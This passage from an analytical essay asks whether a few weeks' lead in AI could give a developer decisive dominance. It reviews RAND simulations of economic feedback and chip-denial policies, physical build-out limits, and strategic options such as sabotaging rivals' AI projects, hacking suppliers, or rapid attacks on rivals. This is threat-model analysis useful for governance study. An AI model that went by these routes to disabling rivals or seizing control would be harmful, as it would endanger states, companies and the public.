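Most physical projects take far longer than six weeks. Sytsma cites estimates of 15 months to 5.5 years for a data centre and 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory. Chan and colleagues point out that even generally superhuman AI might not greatly speed up technological development, because scientific experiments, supply chains for special materials and compliance with regulation all take time.

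In an example from Forethought's article on outgrowing the world, a company with a monopoly on the best AI starts with $1 trillion of productive capital, against about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If its robots and factories double its capital every month, it overtakes the rest of the world in nine months. To do this in six weeks, it would have to double its capital about every five days. Davidson first estimated a doubling time of about a year just after AI can do all human work, which would add only 8 percent in six weeks. He later judged faster growth more plausible, because AI would be much better by the end of a software intelligence explosion.

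In the comments on Forethought's article, Kokotajlo argued that the software and industrial explosions would overlap. He put the chance that superintelligent AI could design and build something like nanobots in less than three months at between 5 and 50 percent. Davidson agreed that the chance was above 5 percent. However, three months is about twice a six-week lead.

Suppliers could also wait for the follower. Davidson's example is ASML, the Dutch company with a monopoly on the machines that make the most advanced chips. ASML could refuse a poor offer from the leader and deal with the follower six months later. A six-week wait would be much easier. Kokotajlo replied that the leader could hack ASML, buy it, or pay its suppliers to work for the leader instead.

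A leader only a few weeks ahead would have to rely on actions that need little construction. Cyberattacks are the obvious option, though Chan and colleagues think AI could speed up attack and defence equally. They see a greater imbalance in biology, where a virus spreads by itself but people have to make vaccines and give them to each patient. A leader might also extend its lead by sabotaging its rivals' AI projects or buying most of the available chips. A lead of weeks is therefore most likely to be decisive if the leader uses it to stop the others from catching up, and rivals who expected this would have a reason to attack first.

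### RAND's model of economic dominance

Sytsma asks whether a lead between two economic blocs would grow or shrink over 20 years. A lead becomes a decisive economic advantage when feedback within the economy keeps widening the gap and the follower cannot restore the balance in time for it to matter. Sytsma says this is "not a claim about coercive dominance" and leaves open whether such an advantage would bring political or military control.

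The gap can grow in three ways:

- In an intelligence explosion, the leader's better AI speeds up its own further improvement.
- In a deployment flywheel, the leader uses AI more widely and learns from this how to improve it, which leads to still wider use.
- In a hardware moat, the leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres, which let it use more AI and learn more.

The spread of technology and the follower's investment tend to narrow the gap. In one of Sytsma's examples, the gaps in technology and deployment would each close at about 20 percent a year on their own, but each also adds 0.9 times its own size to the other every year. When hardware is plentiful, the gaps grow if the product of the two widening effects exceeds the product of the two closing rates. Here the first product is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and the second is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, so the gaps grow even without an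 intelligence explosion.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with random values for the uncertain inputs. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which it pulled ahead for reasons outside the model. The length of the head start affected how large the gap became but barely affected whether it grew, since the blocs converged in about a fifth of the runs in every case. When investment responded quickly, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 46 percent of runs with a three-month head start and 62 percent with a 24-month one.

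With equal populations, a hundredfold gap would be overwhelming, because a leader that spent a tenth of its income on hardware would be spending ten times the follower's entire output. However, the model is linear, so any lead, however small, grows without limit when feedback is strong enough. Sytsma notes that the gap could settle at a very large but finite size if followers caught up faster the further behind they were.

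Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 included an intelligence explosion. This is partly because about 62 percent of all runs had one by assumption. Sytsma drew the strength of the technology feedback evenly from −0.3 to 0.5 and counted any positive value as an intelligence explosion. Roughly 78 percent of the runs with an intelligence explosion reached the hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the others.

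Sytsma also tested whether the follower could prevent this by restricting the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains, which slows the leader's research and use of AI. The follower starts these restrictions when the leader's income per person is five times its own. A fivefold gap in software efficiency could come much earlier. A fivefold income gap is also well short of dominance, since by Forethought's figures, income per person in the United States is about seven times India's.

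The table shows how often the follower kept the gap below a hundredfold until year 20, among runs that would otherwise have reached it.

| Strength of the follower's denial | With an intelligence explosion | Without an intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |

A milder policy of limiting where the leader could sell and use its AI did much worse. Even a strong version succeeded in under 1 percent of runs with an intelligence explosion and 19 percent of runs without one.

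The low success rate against an intelligence explosion depends heavily on how strong a policy Sytsma assumed. Strong denial reduces the technology feedback by 0.06, but in an intelligence explosion that feedback can have any value up to 0.5, so the policy can stop technology from reinforcing itself only in the lowest 12 percent of that range. A policy that halved the feedback might work much more often. The 92.8 percent figure comes from only about 80 runs.

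Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with an intelligence explosion better than the others. In the explosion runs, strong denial succeeded about 25 percent of the time if it began early enough. In the others, tripling the policy's strength at a fivefold gap raised its success rate from 30 to 93 percent, and strong denial worked about equally well across the earlier starting points.

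These results provide little evidence about a delay of a few weeks, because Sytsma tested no head start shorter than three months and the dominance takes years to develop. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a shorter article summarising the report, gives a median time to a hundredfold gap of about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. The fastest runs took about three years. The model also leaves out alliances and military action, and it assumes that AI can do all human work and that companies can deploy it reliably.

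### What would have to be true for a few weeks to be decisive

For a delay of a few weeks to give a competitor a decisive strategic advantage, all of these conditions would have to hold:

1. **The delay costs weeks of progress.** This is plausible for a complete halt or a wait repeated with every model. It is doubtful for a postponed training run, which Lifland estimates would cost Anthropic only two to three days.
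2. **The competitor keeps going.** A law that bound both developers would rule this out.
3. **Software progress becomes very fast.** This condition has the best support, because the initial jump in speed from full automation could be enough, even if r is below 1.
4. **The delayed developer cannot catch up in time.** This is more plausible against a secretive American competitor than against a Chinese one with far fewer chips.
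5. **The competitor can turn better software into dominance within weeks.** This condition has the worst support. It has no historical precedent, and factories and weapons take far longer to build. It would probably require a rapid attack that disabled rivals' AI projects or their ability to retaliate, and nobody has shown that AI could make such an attack succeed.
6. **Nobody else stops the competitor.** Its own government, its suppliers and other states would all have reasons to intervene, though a fast and secret attack might leave them no time.

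Multiplying the separate probabilities of these conditions would understate the danger, because extremely fast software progress would also make it harder to catch up and easier to develop new weapons quickly. Someone who expects superintelligent AI to overcome physical obstacles within weeks therefore has reason to fear even a short delay. But this fear depends mainly on what such an AI could do in the physical world, and estimates of r and software efficiency provide very little evidence about that.
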